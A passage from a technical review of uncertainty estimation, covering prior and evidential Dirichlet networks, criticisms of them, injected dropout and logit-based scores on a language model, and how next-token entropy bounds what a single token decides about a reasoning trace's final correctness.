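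They fixed this by swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence. The best output is then Dir(51, 51), whose parameters are the average of the two targets' parameters. The change also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 14.7% with the old loss alone, 7.5% with the new loss, and 8.0% for an ordinary network. The 2018 network had avoided most of the increase in error by adding cross-entropy to its loss.

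### Evidence and unassigned belief

Sensoy and colleagues arrive at the Dirichlet from the theory of evidence, which allows some belief to remain unassigned to any class. Their network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class. The Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, and the belief in each class and the unassigned belief are

$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad u+\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k=1 .$$

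With no evidence at all, every $\alpha_k$ is 1, the Dirichlet is flat, and $u$ is 1.

The paper illustrates this with ten classes. Suppose the belief in the first class is 0.8 and the belief in each of the others is 0. The unassigned belief $u$ is then 0.2. Since $u=K/S$, the precision $S$ is 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the first class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The Dirichlet has parameters (41, 1, …, 1), so the predicted probability of the first class is 41/50, or 0.82.

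If the 40 units of evidence are split evenly between two classes, each of those classes has a predicted probability of 0.42, but $u$ is still 0.2, because $K/S$ depends on the total evidence and the number of classes, not on how the evidence is divided. In the earlier table, $K/S$ is 0.02 for both Dir(99, 1) and Dir(50, 50), and 1 for Dir(1, 1). With 1,000 classes, the same 40 units would give a $u$ of 0.96.

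An evidential network has almost the same design as an ordinary classifier. Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax with a function that outputs non-negative numbers, and treat those numbers as evidence. They train the network with the squared error, averaged over draws from the Dirichlet. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and $\hat p_k=\alpha_k/S$, the loss for one example is

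$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right].$$

The squared term penalises wrong predictions, and the fraction penalises spread. In the ten-class example, if the first class is correct, the squared terms add up to 0.036 and the fractions to 0.006. If another class is correct, the squared terms add up to 1.636 and the fractions still add up to 0.006. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss depends on the precision, because a larger $S$ shrinks the fractions.

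That alone would increase the evidence for both familiar and unfamiliar patterns. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty for evidence that supports the wrong classes. They reset the correct class's parameter to 1 and measure the KL divergence between the resulting Dirichlet and the flat one. In the example, the penalty is zero if the first class is correct, because every parameter becomes 1, and large if another class is correct, because the first class's parameter stays at 41. The weight on this penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, to give the network time to learn the classes first.

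"Evidence" is a loose name for the network's output, which is a number learned by minimizing the training loss, not a count of similar training examples.

### What the original tests measured

Malinin and Gales ran separate tests for detecting the classifier's mistakes on familiar images and for detecting images from an unfamiliar dataset. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so chance is 50. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets. In the noisy test, Malinin and Gales added strong random noise to the images during both training and testing.

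| Score | Mistakes on CIFAR-10 | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Omniglot vs noisy MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, maximum probability | 92.4 | 90.1 | – |
| Plain network, entropy | 92.3 | 90.8 | 58.4 |
| MC dropout, maximum probability | 92.5 | 89.6 | – |
| MC dropout, entropy | 92.0 | 90.6 | 58.4 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 90.4 | 83.7 | 79.1 |
| Prior network, maximum probability | 92.2 | 98.1 | – |
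| Prior network, mutual information | 92.1 | 98.2 | 22.3 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 90.9 | 98.5 | 99.8 |

No measure beat the probability of the predicted class at detecting mistakes on CIFAR-10. With MC dropout, its AUROC was 92.5, compared with 92.0 for entropy and 90.4 for mutual information. The prior network's AUROC was no better. It did lead on the area under the precision–recall curve, 52.7 to 48.7, but that metric tends to rise with the number of mistakes, and the prior network made slightly more of them (8.5% against 8.0%). On MNIST, the prior network had the best AUROC for detecting mistakes, 99.0, but that score also came from the probability of the predicted class. Its differential entropy scored only 92.9.

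The prior network was much better at detecting unfamiliar images. On SVHN, its maximum probability scored 98.1, almost as high as its differential entropy at 98.5. Most of the improvement there must come from training on unfamiliar images, and very little from using differential entropy as the score.

In the noisy test, differential entropy separated digits from Omniglot characters much better than a plain network's entropy did. Noise makes the digits ambiguous, so a plain network has high entropy on both. The plain network's AUROC fell from 98.8 without noise to 58.4 with it, while the prior network's differential entropy stayed at 99.8.

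The prior network's mutual information scored 22.3 in the same test, so it was usually higher on the familiar digits. The flaw in the 2018 loss probably explains this. If the network produced outputs like Dir(0.1, 0.1) for ambiguous digits and a nearly flat Dirichlet for Omniglot characters, mutual information would be higher for the digits, even though differential entropy would correctly be higher for the Omniglot characters.

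Which inputs a prior network marks as unfamiliar also depends on the unfamiliar examples used to train it. Malinin and Gales used the corrected loss to train a network on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar images. The network separated CIFAR-100 perfectly from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, but scored only 57.8 at separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 76.5 on that comparison.

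Sensoy and colleagues also focused on unfamiliar and altered images. They trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, then trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five. The evidential network's predictions on unfamiliar images were much closer to uniform than those of MC dropout and other methods. But the comparison used entropy for every method, to be fair to those without $K/S$, so it is stronger evidence for the training method than for $K/S$ as a score.

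They did test $K/S$ within their own network by rejecting predictions whose uncertainty was above a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining predictions rose as they lowered the threshold, eventually reaching 100%. Rejecting predictions with low maximum probability would often give a similar curve, and they didn't report whether $K/S$ was any better.

These measures have a good record at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but no clear advantage over plain confidence at detecting mistakes. They may therefore add little when applied to reasoning, where a model can make mistakes on familiar kinds of problems, such as writing "3 × 12 = 34".

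### Does the precision measure knowledge?

The main criticism of these methods, made in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022), is that minimising a loss on ordinary labels does not reward a network for representing its uncertainty accurately. A network can learn that a coin lands heads half the time from the outcomes of many tosses, but no dataset has labels for how uncertain the network should be about that figure.

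Suppose a network predicts a coin toss with a Dirichlet distribution, and its logarithmic loss is averaged over draws from that distribution. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the loss is 1.000 for Dir(1, 1), 0.698 for Dir(50, 50), and 0.693 for complete certainty that the coin is fair. Expressing ignorance therefore always gives a higher loss than expressing certainty that the probability is one half, however few tosses the network has seen. Bengs and colleagues prove that, for the usual losses without a penalty, the best output puts all its weight on a single set of probabilities, whatever the sample size.

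A penalty for moving away from the flat Dirichlet prevents this collapse, but somebody has to choose its weight. In a simulation with ten tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues found that raising the weight from 0.00001 to 0.1 increased the uncertainty from zero to about three-quarters of its maximum, even though the data were equally informative in both cases.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what a large family of these methods learns. The family includes prior networks with the corrected 2019 loss. If $\eta(x)$ stands for the true class probabilities of an input, then with unlimited data and perfect training the output is

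$$\mathrm{Dir}\big(\mathbf 1+\nu\,\eta(x)\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones and $\nu$ is a number that the developer sets. The precision on familiar inputs is therefore $K+\nu$. With two equally likely words and $\nu=98$, the output is Dir(50, 50). With $\nu=8$ it would be Dir(5, 5), and more data would not change either answer.

Their experiments matched the theory. As they trained on more images, test accuracy rose but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. Their theorem also covers a squared-error loss, though without a simple formula for the result. This loss is like the one Sensoy and colleagues used, except that it also penalises evidence for the correct class.

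Jürgens and colleagues tested whether evidential networks correctly estimate how much predictions vary with the training data. They measured this variation by drawing 100 training sets from one source, training an ordinary network on each, and comparing the networks' predictions. The evidential networks' uncertainty was far from the measured variation, especially for inputs outside the range of the training data, and none of the penalty weights they tried made much difference.

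These methods can detect unfamiliar inputs even if their absolute scores aren't meaningful, as long as unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and think it probably explains the good results. Shen and colleagues show that the training closely resembles an existing method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, in which a network learns a large total output for familiar data and a small one for the rest. Malinin and Gales also state that they chose the target precision by hand. The criticism counts against reading precision as a measure of how much the network has learned, and much less against using it to flag unfamiliar inputs.

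This detection can be fragile, though. In the 2019 paper, a prior network separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.2. Shen and colleagues got only 72.6 with the same method. They traced such conflicting results to batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, and detection improved when they removed it.

Shen and colleagues also found that two of the three proofs in the earlier criticism by Bengs and colleagues treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0, when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the theorem about penalties that are too weak no longer holds. The result about training without a penalty still holds, and Shen and colleagues prove a stronger version of the third result, showing that with any penalty of this kind, some uncertainty persists even with infinite data.

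A 2023 follow-up by Bengs and colleagues argued that virtually no loss could reward a network for accurately reporting this kind of uncertainty. Shen and colleagues reply that the argument applies only to losses based on individual labels. If a developer can first construct a sensible distribution over predictions, they can train a network to match it.

They recommend this remedy. They trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the data, then trained a single Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The Dirichlet network's mutual information fell towards zero as the training set grew, as epistemic uncertainty on familiar data should. It was among the best methods for detecting both unfamiliar images and mistakes, but they scored mistake detection by total uncertainty, which doesn't separate out the epistemic part.

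This requires only a single pass at test time, but the 100 networks must be trained first, which would take a prohibitive amount of compute for a large language model. The Dirichlet network also reproduces any faults in the networks it is trained to copy. If they all converge on the same even split, as in Young's coin experiments, it will have high precision there even though they lack the relevant knowledge.

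## How are these scores computed on a language model?

The image classifiers in the last two sections choose between a hundred classes or fewer, and one prediction doesn't affect the next. Qwen3-4B chooses between about 152,000 tokens, and each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Researchers can calculate all the same scores for Qwen3-4B, but they have to make choices that affect what the scores mean.

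### Full and truncated entropy

With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is ln 152,000, or 11.9 nats. Some researchers divide the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) defines a model's confidence as one minus this ratio. An even split between two tokens then has a confidence of 0.94, so a high score doesn't mean the model strongly favors one token. Dividing by a constant doesn't change how positions rank by entropy.

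Truncated entropy changes the ranking. It uses only the $k$ most probable tokens, usually with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues used the top 16 valid tokens to choose positions for their experiment on local scores and viability. With $k=16$ and rescaling, the maximum entropy is ln 16, or 2.77 nats.

Temperature also affects the scores. A sampler divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. The table shows both effects on two invented distributions.

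| Next-token probabilities at temperature 1 | Full entropy | Top-16 entropy | Full, temperature 0.5 | Full, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.0001 on each of 1,000 others | 1.016 | 0.017 | 0.0002 | 6.60 |

The second distribution has higher full entropy at temperature 1 but far lower top-16 entropy. Truncation is better for finding forks, since none of the 1,000 unlikely tokens is a serious alternative. But a sampler at temperature 1 will still pick one of them a tenth of the time, and the truncated score doesn't reflect that.

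Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also reverses the ranking, so an AUROC for entropy applies only to the temperature at which the researchers computed the entropy. Viability depends on the temperature at which the model generates text, which may be different.

### Adding dropout to a model that has none

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires a distribution over the model's parameters. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that large models have too many parameters for the usual approximations, and that outsiders often can't access those parameters. MC dropout takes less computation, but it relies on dropout layers, which many current models don't have.

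Developers now have less need for dropout because they usually train on each piece of text only once, which gives the model little chance to overfit. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a dropout rate of 0.1, while the LLaMA papers don't report using it. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and the ones without it did better at predicting text and on tests of grammar and question answering.

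Anyone who wants dropout passes from such a model has to inject the dropout afterwards. For Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues did this with forward hooks, which are pieces of code that intercept a layer's output while the model runs:

1. Run the model normally up to the last four layers.
2. At the output of each of those layers, set every entry of the vector to zero with probability 0.1, and scale up the rest to compensate.
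3. Record the next-token probabilities.
4. Repeat with fresh random masks, for five passes in all.

A transformer layer's output is a running vector that also contains the contributions of all the earlier layers. These hooks delete entries from that vector, so they are harsher than the usual dropout during training, which acts on the update a layer is about to add. Together, the four masks leave only 66% of the entries unmasked. The method doesn't perturb the earlier layers, so it can't detect sensitivity there.

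The Bayesian argument for MC dropout depends on training with dropout. Here the model was trained without it, so its weights were never adjusted to work under random masks. The passes therefore measure how much a prediction changes when the masks slightly damage the network, which is more a perturbation test than a sample from a posterior.

In *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks*, Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023) compared injected dropout with ordinary dropout on regression problems. They argue that errors grow quickly as the injected rate rises, because the network was trained without dropout. At very low rates, the passes barely differ, so the estimated uncertainty is much too small. To correct the estimates, they multiply the variance by a constant, chosen so that the scaled variance matches the squared errors on a validation set. With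 this correction, injected dropout was competitive with ordinary dropout.

However, multiplying every score by a constant can't improve the AUROC. The dropout rate and the choice of layers can change the ranking, and neither has a standard setting in language models.

Sengupta and colleagues use dropout mutual information when training a small model to imitate a larger one. They skip an update when the larger model's score is high and the smaller model's is low, judging each score against that model's own recent scores rather than by its absolute value. They also argue that plain entropy can stand in for mutual information. If every pass is nearly certain, the average entropy of the passes is close to zero, so mutual information almost equals predictive entropy. This assumption fails at a fork where every pass splits its probability evenly, because entropy is high there but mutual information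 is zero.

### Does dropout damage the predictions?

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested 19 transformers, with 100 dropout passes on each test item. Turning on dropout at the common rate of 0.1 lowered accuracy in 10 of the 19. The worst case was a version of RoBERTa specialised in question answering, which fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing on a task with two balanced classes.

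The drop in accuracy in 10 models is weak evidence by itself, because random variation would lower accuracy in about half the models even if dropout made no systematic difference. The paper's abstract describes all ten as severely degraded, but only five lost at least 4.4 percentage points. Caiado and Hahsler also scored each pass separately and averaged the accuracies, whereas MC dropout normally averages the probabilities before choosing a class, which often cancels out some of the noise.

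They report that dropout harmed factual recall much more than reasoning. At a dropout rate of 0.6, accuracy fell from about 80% to 53% on the recall items and stayed near 50% on the reasoning items. But accuracy on the reasoning items was already at chance without dropout, so it could hardly fall further.

The study gives good reason to check whether a model still works with dropout switched on before interpreting disagreement between its outputs as uncertainty. But all 19 models were small, with at most about 355 million parameters, and none of them had to generate text, so the study doesn't establish how a modern reasoning model responds to dropout.

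### Estimating Dirichlet precision from dropout passes

Liu and colleagues also report a Dirichlet precision for each position. Qwen3-4B doesn't output a Dirichlet, so they estimate the precision by moment matching, which means finding the Dirichlet whose mean and variance match those of the dropout passes.

If a Dirichlet has mean $m$ and precision $S$, the probability of token $k$ has variance $m_k(1-m_k)/(S+1)$. Since the $m_k$ add up to 1, the variances of all the tokens add up to

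$$V=\sum_k\frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{S+1}=\frac{1-\lVert m\rVert^2}{S+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad S=\frac{1-\lVert m\rVert^2}{V}-1 .$$

Here $\lVert m\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared $m_k$. The average of the passes provides $m$, and their sample variances provide $V$.

Suppose two passes give "has" and "buys" the probabilities (0.52, 0.48) and (0.50, 0.50). The summed variance is 0.0004 and the precision is about 1,250. If the passes instead give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the summed variance is 0.64 and the precision is 0.5/0.64 − 1 = −0.22, which is impossible for a Dirichlet distribution.

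The problem comes from the usual formula for a sample variance, which divides by $T-1$ instead of $T$, where $T$ is the number of passes. Dividing by $T$ would give a summed variance of 0.32 and a precision of 0.56. Dividing by $T$ can never give a negative precision, because the variance of probability lists around their average $m$ can't exceed $1-\lVert m\rVert^2$. Dividing by $T-1$ makes the variance correct on average, but the result is $T/(T-1)$ times as large, which can push it over that limit. This factor is 2 with two passes, 1.25 with five and 1.01 with a hundred.

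With five passes, the estimate is negative when the variance is above 80% of its maximum. This happens when each pass gives a nearly certain prediction but the predictions differ. Liu and colleagues replace any value below one millionth with one millionth before taking the logarithm. This correctly places these positions at the low-precision end of the scale, but gives them all the same score.

This estimate is very different from the output of a trained evidential network. Like mutual information, it summarizes how much the passes disagree, and its value depends on the dropout strength. It also doesn't fit the evidential formula $u=K/S$, where $u$ is a share of belief between 0 and 1. An evidential network gives every class a parameter of at least 1, so $S$ is never below $K$. Here, a precision of $S=1{,}250$ over $K=152{,}000$ tokens would make $u$ about 122. If this estimate fails to predict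 viability, that is evidence against injected dropout, but it doesn't show how well a trained Dirichlet network would do.

### Reading logits as evidence

The formula $u=K/S$ has its own difficulty with a large vocabulary. If $E$ is the total evidence, then $S=K+E$ and

$$u=\frac{K}{K+E}.$$

The uncertainty $u$ falls to 0.5 only when $E=K$. This takes 10 units of evidence with ten classes and 152,000 with Qwen3-4B's vocabulary. The 40 units that reduced $u$ to 0.2 in the earlier ten-class example would leave it at 0.9997 for Qwen3-4B.

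*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces LogTokU, which uses only the few tokens with the largest logits and takes those logits directly as evidence. It needs one run and no extra training. The researchers motivate it with a request to name an American president. LLaMA-2's most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned many correct answers. Probabilities can't distinguish this case from one where the model has learned no answer, and the researchers hoped the size of the logits could.

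Their epistemic score is

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}=\frac{1}{1+\bar\alpha},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the $k$-th largest logit and $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the top $K$. It is 0.5 when the average logit is 1.

As the previous section explained, cross-entropy training does not fix the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues give the example of the logits (20, 18) and (30, 28), which both produce probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The logits (2, 0) produce the same probabilities too, but the epistemic score is 0.050 for the first pair, 0.033 for the second and 0.5 for the third. Their aleatoric score has a related problem. It treats (20, 18) as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution with a mean of (0.53, 0.47), which gives 0.68 nats, close to the maximum for two tokens. The entropy of the model's actual prediction is only 0.37 nats.

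Ma and colleagues reply that training does constrain the level. They rewrite cross-entropy as an evidential loss plus other terms, and argue that the other terms penalise shifts in the logits. The algebra is correct, but the terms still add up to cross-entropy. When the logits change from (20, 18) to (30, 28) and the first token is correct, the evidential term rises from 0.644 to 0.660, the other terms fall by 0.016, and the total stays at 0.127. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k-y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. These derivatives add up to zero, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together.

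The level could still carry information by accident, since the same weights produce the logits in every context. The results suggest that it sometimes does. In one experiment, models labelled the emotions in tweets, and EU alone determined whether they added a second label. This rule beat the best alternative, which used entropy, by 1.6 to 11.4 points across all six models. But every decision came at the same place in the same prompt, and logit levels are easier to compare there than at distant points in a long trace.

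The other main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LogTokU's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was between 0.70 and 0.80, and entropy's was between 0.64 and 0.73. But LogTokU's score was based on the product of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, so it is unclear how much the level of the logits contributed. One could check this directly by shifting the logits at every position to a common level and seeing whether LogTokU still outperforms entropy.

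*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies this idea to models whose logits are hidden. It runs their responses through a second model and treats that model's largest logits as evidence. The amount of evidence therefore depends on how the second model was trained.

### From tokens to sequences

Malinin and Gales (2020) extended ensemble measures from single tokens to whole sequences in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. They trained ten translation models for each of two language pairs, and six speech recognisers, each from different random starting weights. Training several models is feasible at that size but takes a great deal of compute for a large language model.

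Computing the entropy over all possible sequences directly is hopeless, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can form about $6\times10^{51}$ sequences. The chain rule for entropy makes it possible to estimate:

$$H(y_1,\dots,y_L)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb E\big[H(y_l\mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})\big].$$

Each term is the entropy at one position, averaged over the texts that could come before it. Malinin and Gales therefore generate sequences and average either the token entropies along them or the negative log-probabilities of the generated tokens. They divide both by length because longer sequences otherwise tend to have higher entropy.

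Mutual information is harder to extend from tokens to sequences. Averaging the token values along sequences from the combined ensemble takes little compute, but Malinin and Gales note that the result doesn't converge to the true sequence value, however many sequences are used. Suppose one of two equally weighted models always writes "a" and the other always writes "b". The most you can learn from a sequence is which model wrote it, so the mutual information can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. But if both models keep equal weight at every position, adding up the token scores counts the same disagreement at each token, and the total grows by 0.693 nats every time.

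They propose reverse mutual information instead:

$$\mathcal M=\mathbb E_{y\sim \bar P}\,\mathbb E_\omega\left[\ln\frac{\bar P(y)}{P(y\mid\omega)}\right],$$

where $\bar P$ is the ensemble's combined prediction. It measures how far the individual models are from the combination, and sequences drawn from the combination are enough to estimate it correctly.

The simplest score, the probability of the generated token, was again the best at detecting errors. On clean speech, where 3.8% of the transcribed tokens were wrong, its area under the precision–recall curve was 36.3, compared with 34.7 for entropy, 32.7 for mutual information and 3.8 for a random score. Malinin and Gales explain that entropy reflects the chance of an error at that position, whereas the token's own probability reflects the chance that this particular token is wrong.

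Disagreement between models was more useful for detecting unfamiliar input. When given German sentences, the English-to-German translators confidently copied the text. Measures of total uncertainty detected these sentences with an AUROC of at most 0.41, worse than chance, while the best version of reverse mutual information, a measure of disagreement, reached 0.89. This is good evidence that disagreement is useful in ensembles of separately trained models, but injected dropout may not produce the same kind of disagreement.

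### Belief in answers nobody sampled

Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several complete answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the entropy of the groups' probabilities. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) object that rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 ignores possible answers that weren't sampled.

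Their example is the question "For whose coronation did William Walton write a march?" The sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other. Their relative probabilities are the same in both, so semantic entropy is too, even though the model in the second scenario gives 60% of its probability to answers outside the sample.

Evidential semantic entropy treats this missing probability as belief that could belong to any answer. The second scenario has five possible meanings, including "some other answer", so each receives a fifth of the missing 0.6. This raises the probability of George VI from the sampled 0.25 to 0.37. The method similarly splits the belief in a vague answer such as "Queen Elizabeth" between Elizabeth II and any other Elizabeth. The entropy of the resulting distribution is 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second.

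This method uses the theory of evidence, as Sensoy and colleagues did, but doesn't train an evidential network. It calculates the unassigned belief from the probabilities of actual answers, so shifting all the logits equally doesn't change it. In 40 experiments, on ten models and four sets of questions, it beat each of seven other methods significantly more often than not, though often by small margins. With Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.817 for semantic entropy.

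Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues limit the method to short answers, because any particular long text is very improbable. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole text has a probability of about 0.00004. Five such reasoning traces would leave 99.98% of the belief unassigned, even if all five reached the same answer. Adjusting for length can't fix this, because the adjusted probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

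## What can uncertainty at one token imply about the final answer?

Every local score described so far comes from the model's prediction of the next token, but the final answer may be thousands of tokens away. Viability connects the two because a prefix's viability depends on the viability of the longer prefixes that the next token could create.

### Viability is an average over next tokens

Suppose the model is at prefix $h$ and is about to sample a token $y$. Every continuation has to begin with some token, so

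$$V(h)=\sum_y p(y\mid h)\,V(h,y),$$

where $V(h,y)$ is the viability once the model has written $y$. The probabilities here are the ones the sampler actually uses, after any change of temperature.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) use this identity to estimate how likely each answer is at a given position. They sample continuations after every possible next token with a probability of at least 0.05, then weight each token's results by its probability.

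Viability can rise or fall with each token, but its expected change is zero. A sequence with this property is a martingale, which *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes as a model of a fair game, in which your expected holdings after the next round equal your holdings now. *Just on Time* (2026) uses the general rule that the probability of any fixed event is a martingale as the context grows. Viability therefore already includes the chance that the model will later make or correct a mistake.

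The identity also limits how much a likely token can change viability. A token with probability 0.99 can raise or lower it by at most 0.01, because all the other tokens together have a probability of only 0.01. But fifty such tokens in a row could lower viability by as much as 0.39, even if the model is never very uncertain about the next token.

This limit is a useful check on experiments. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated viability at each token in 1,610 traces, using 64 continuations per position, and looked for tokens where it fell sharply. Depending on the model, 9% to 48% of these "cliffs" were at tokens with a probability above 0.99. The smallest drop that counted as a cliff was 0.18. The limit rules out a drop that large at such a token, so these cliffs are probably sampling noise. When viability is near 0.5, noise alone would produce a cliff at about 3 positions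 in 1,000, and many traces had hundreds of tested positions.

### Entropy is a ceiling on what the next token decides

Let $C$ stand for whether the final answer is correct. The mutual information between the next token and $C$ is the average amount by which seeing the token reduces uncertainty about correctness. It differs from dropout mutual information, which concerns the model's parameters. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed measures of this kind for how much an action contributes to an outcome. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, apply the idea to tokens and prove that

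$$I(y;C\mid h)=H(y\mid h)-H(y\mid h,C)\le H(y\mid h).$$

The subtracted term is the entropy the next token would still have if we knew whether the trace would succeed. It can't be negative, so the information can't exceed the token's entropy. The two are equal only if the outcome determines the token, as when one of two possible tokens always leads to the right answer and the other never does.

Low entropy therefore means that little is decided here, on average. High entropy leaves room for a decisive choice but doesn't imply one.

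Given this ceiling, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the root-mean-square change in viability at the next token to $\sqrt{H/2}$. For an entropy of 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.1. At 0.5 nats or more, the limit adds no information, because the root-mean-square change can never exceed 0.5.

Even a whole trace can carry at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about whether its answer is correct, because correctness has only two possible values. *IAPO* (2026) uses the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information a completion carries about the answer is the sum of what each token adds. The same rule applies to correctness. If a trace has 5,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.1 nats, its total entropy is 500 nats, of which at most 0.693 can be information about whether the trace will succeed. The rest is variation among traces with the same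 outcome.

### Three cases

In each of these invented cases, the model chooses between two next tokens.

| Case | Token probabilities | Viability after each | Entropy | Viability now | Information about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (b) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| (c) | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.03 | 0.030 |

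Case (a) is like the harmless choice between "has" and "buys" in the baker problem. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives a real example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solving grade-school problems. Solutions starting with any of the twenty most likely first tokens were correct about equally often, even though the probabilities of those tokens fell steeply from the first to the twentieth. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that most high-entropy tokens were common functional terms such as "times" or formatting symbols such as line breaks.

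In case (b) the entropy is the same, but the choice of token nearly determines the final answer. For example, the model might be about to write either a minus or a plus sign after "36". The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls tokens that sharply change the chance of success "pivotal tokens".

A formula from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, explains why the next-token distribution can't distinguish (a) from (b). They show that writing a token multiplies the odds of success by

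$$\frac{p(y\mid h,\text{ success})}{p(y\mid h,\text{ failure})}.$$

In case (b), the better token comes next in 95% of the continuations that succeed and 5% of those that fail. The ratio is 19, so the odds go from 1:1 to 19:1, which is a viability of 0.95. In case (a), each token is equally common among successes and failures, and the ratio is 1. But the next-token distribution is a mixture of these two distributions:

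$$p(y\mid h)=V(h)\,p(y\mid h,\text{ success})+\big(1-V(h)\big)\,p(y\mid h,\text{ failure}).$$

The model outputs only the mixture, which is an even split in both cases. Separating it into its two distributions requires knowing how the continuations end.

Case (c) could arise after the model miscopies a number from the question. The likely token continues the faulty calculation, and the unlikely one is "Wait". The low entropy is a correct sign that little is decided here on average, since the likely token lowers viability only from 0.029 to 0.02. But entropy doesn't measure viability itself, and this trace is already almost certain to fail. If the likely token had a viability of 0.98 instead of 0.02, the entropy would still be 0.056, but the viability of the prefix would be 0.98.

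The unlikely token in case (c) would make success about 31 times as probable. The information is still small because it is an average over tokens, and this token is sampled only once in a hundred times. A low-entropy position can therefore be a very good place to intervene, even though the model's own sampling rarely changes anything there.

### Do mutual information and evidential scores escape the problem?

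Dropout mutual information and evidential uncertainty may also fail to distinguish (a) from (b), because neither calculation uses the viability after each token. If every dropout pass gives an even split, dropout mutual information is zero in both cases. An evidential network might output Dir(50, 50) in both, with an unassigned belief of 0.02.

The scores distinguish different kinds of uncertainty about the next token, but they don't measure how the choice of token affects the final answer. For example, dropout mutual information is high if one pass assigns high probability to "has" and another to "buys", even though the reasoning could continue correctly with either word.

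These scores also lack the one guarantee that entropy provides, that a low value means little is decided at this position on average. In case (b), dropout mutual information can be zero and unassigned belief 0.02 while the next token carries 0.495 nats of information about correctness. The guarantee applies only to the entropy of the distribution the model samples from, so it holds only approximately for predictive entropy averaged over dropout passes.

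Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, call token entropy "locally blind" because correctness is a property of the whole trace. They propose effective entropy, which counts only traces that a checker has accepted as correct. This measure depends on correctness, which suits their aim of training models. But it needs finished traces and a way to check them, so it can't provide a low-compute warning partway through a trace.

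### What would link a local score to viability?

A local score could still predict viability if the two are correlated in practice. Using a score to warn of failure requires assuming that, among prefixes for the same problem, average viability falls as the score rises.

One can reasonably argue that high dropout mutual information at one token should help predict a wrong final answer. Disagreement between dropout passes may indicate that the model has not learned enough to choose a token. It is then more likely to write a wrong step, which makes a wrong final answer more likely.

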